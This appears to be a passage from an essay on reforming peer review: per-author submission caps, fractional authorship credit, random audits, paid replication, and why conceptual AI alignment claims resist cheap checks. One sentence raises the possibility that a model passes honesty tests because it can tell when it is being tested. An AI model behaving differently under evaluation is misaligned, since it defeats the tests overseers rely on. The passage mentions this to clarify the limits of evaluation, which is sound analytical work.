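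High limits on submissions per author affect few people. ICLR set its limit at 20, which fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded the year before. Its stricter rule lets each person submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of its 2026 submissions were papers of this kind. Reviewers accepted them at about half the usual rate, but some were excellent. STOC also had a limit. Its organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800, and its public list has 1,665. There might have been more without the limit.

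Limits on submissions per author can also hurt people who haven't reached them. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) points out that a professor who reaches the limit can block a student co-author's only submission. Conferences often enforce limits by desk-rejecting the extra papers, which may be good ones. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) calculates from 11 years of ICLR data that choosing more carefully which papers to drop could avoid up to 19% of these rejections.

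One remedy is to charge each author less for a paper with many authors, but this rewards people for adding names. Shah's solution uses a model of credit in which the lead author of a paper with *a* authors gets a share of 1/*Hₐ*, where

*Hₐ* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*a*.

If the paper also counts as 1/*Hₐ* of a paper against each author's allowance, a lead author gains nothing by padding the author list. A lead author allowed two solo papers could instead have 5.7 nine-author papers, if fractions of a paper were possible, but would get only 0.35 of the credit for each, for the same total of 2.

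TMLR uses a more generous version. According to 机器之心, it allows two solo papers a year or nine papers with nine authors, and twice as many for active reviewers and editors. By the same model, nine papers padded with the same eight co-authors would give their lead author 3.2 units of credit instead of 2. Each co-author would use up their whole allowance, so this works only if they don't plan to submit anything else. ICLR's organizers worry about a similar trade, in which qualified reviewers agree to be listed as authors of papers they didn't work on.

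The more basic objection to a submission limit is that it treats carefully checked and unchecked papers alike. Reviewers get more time per paper, but authors can still use their whole allowance on unchecked work.

**Random audits** can detect whether authors skipped checks. Suppose an author can save 20 hours by skipping a check, the journal audits 5% of papers, and an audit detects a skipped check 80% of the time. The author then has a 4% chance of being caught, so the penalty outweighs the time saved only if it is equivalent to losing more than 500 hours, or about three months' work. A one-year ban might well be that severe.

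Without penalties, audits have to be far more common. Liu and colleagues model authors who can either aim to please reviewers or do riskier, more valuable research. An audited paper simply gets a careful review. With their illustrative numbers, pleasing reviewers puts an author 0.1 points behind if reviews are careful and 0.3 points ahead if they are superficial. If a share *a* of papers gets careful reviews and the rest get superficial ones, the advantage of pleasing reviewers is

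0.3(1 − *a*) − 0.1*a* = 0.3 − 0.4*a*,

which disappears only when *a* reaches 75%. Few journals could afford that.

An auditor who finds an error can't easily tell a skipped check from an honest mistake, which is the objection to penalties. A checking record would help because it names the check, so the auditor can ask for the files. It would also shorten each audit.

**Paid checking** doesn't require punishing anyone. The ERROR project already pays people to find mistakes in influential psychology papers. Liu and colleagues suggest going further: authors would list their important claims with feasible tests, and outsiders would be paid for reproducing a result, finding a counterexample or documenting a correction. Confirming a claim would require the same standard of evidence as refuting it.

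Re-running every paper would be expensive. TMLR sends about 370 papers a month to reviewers. If re-running each one took ten hours at $60 an hour, the bill would be $222,000 a month for a journal run by volunteers. Authors could pay, but then checkers would have a reason to please them, and researchers without grants would be at a disadvantage. Checking only a random sample, or only claims that other people are about to rely on, would cost less.

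### Claims that no cheap test can settle

Conceptual research on AI safety is hard to check with any of these methods. AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of it is empirical, such as training a model in two ways and measuring which version lies less often. Conceptual work instead tries to predict how a system more capable than its overseers would behave, or to determine whether a proposed way of supervising it could work even in principle. Nobody can run that system yet, and errors discovered after it exists might be found too late to fix.

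Reviewers can often check part of a paper's argument. Suppose a paper argues that a model is safe to deploy because it has passed 1,000 honesty tests. If the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will encounter, then passing all 1,000 means its true failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A student can verify this in minutes. But the conclusion also depends on whether the tests resemble deployment, which the calculation can't show. They may not if the model can tell when it is being tested.

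This matters more as AI models do more alignment research. In a 2025 essay on whether that research can be automated safely, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that conceptual work is harder to evaluate than empirical work. Carlsmith hopes AI will automate the empirical part first, and that the results will make it easier to trust AI with the conceptual part. This could work if experiments show how often a model's arguments mislead people on questions with known answers. It's less clear that a good record would carry over to questions where nobody knows the answer.

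Liu and colleagues would leave conceptual claims to expert judgement, because these claims produce no replication result for a market to pay out on. Expert judgement is weak evidence here, since the experts may share assumptions. A reader can still ask whether the argument would also prove something known to be false, whether it works in a simple model where every step can be calculated, and whether someone who rejects the conclusion has read it and said which premise they dispute. Each check takes a specialist hours or days and can expose a bad argument, but passing it doesn't show that the argument is sound.

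Requiring tests that a field can't supply would also be a mistake. Jessica Hullman distinguishes checks for basic integrity, such as looking for fake citations, from signals that supposedly measure quality, such as whether a study was preregistered or replicates. When journals reward those signals, authors shift their effort towards them and away from theory and exploratory work. A conceptual paper could still include a checking record. In it, the authors might label their central claim "argued, not tested", name the critics who had read it, and state what observation would change their minds.
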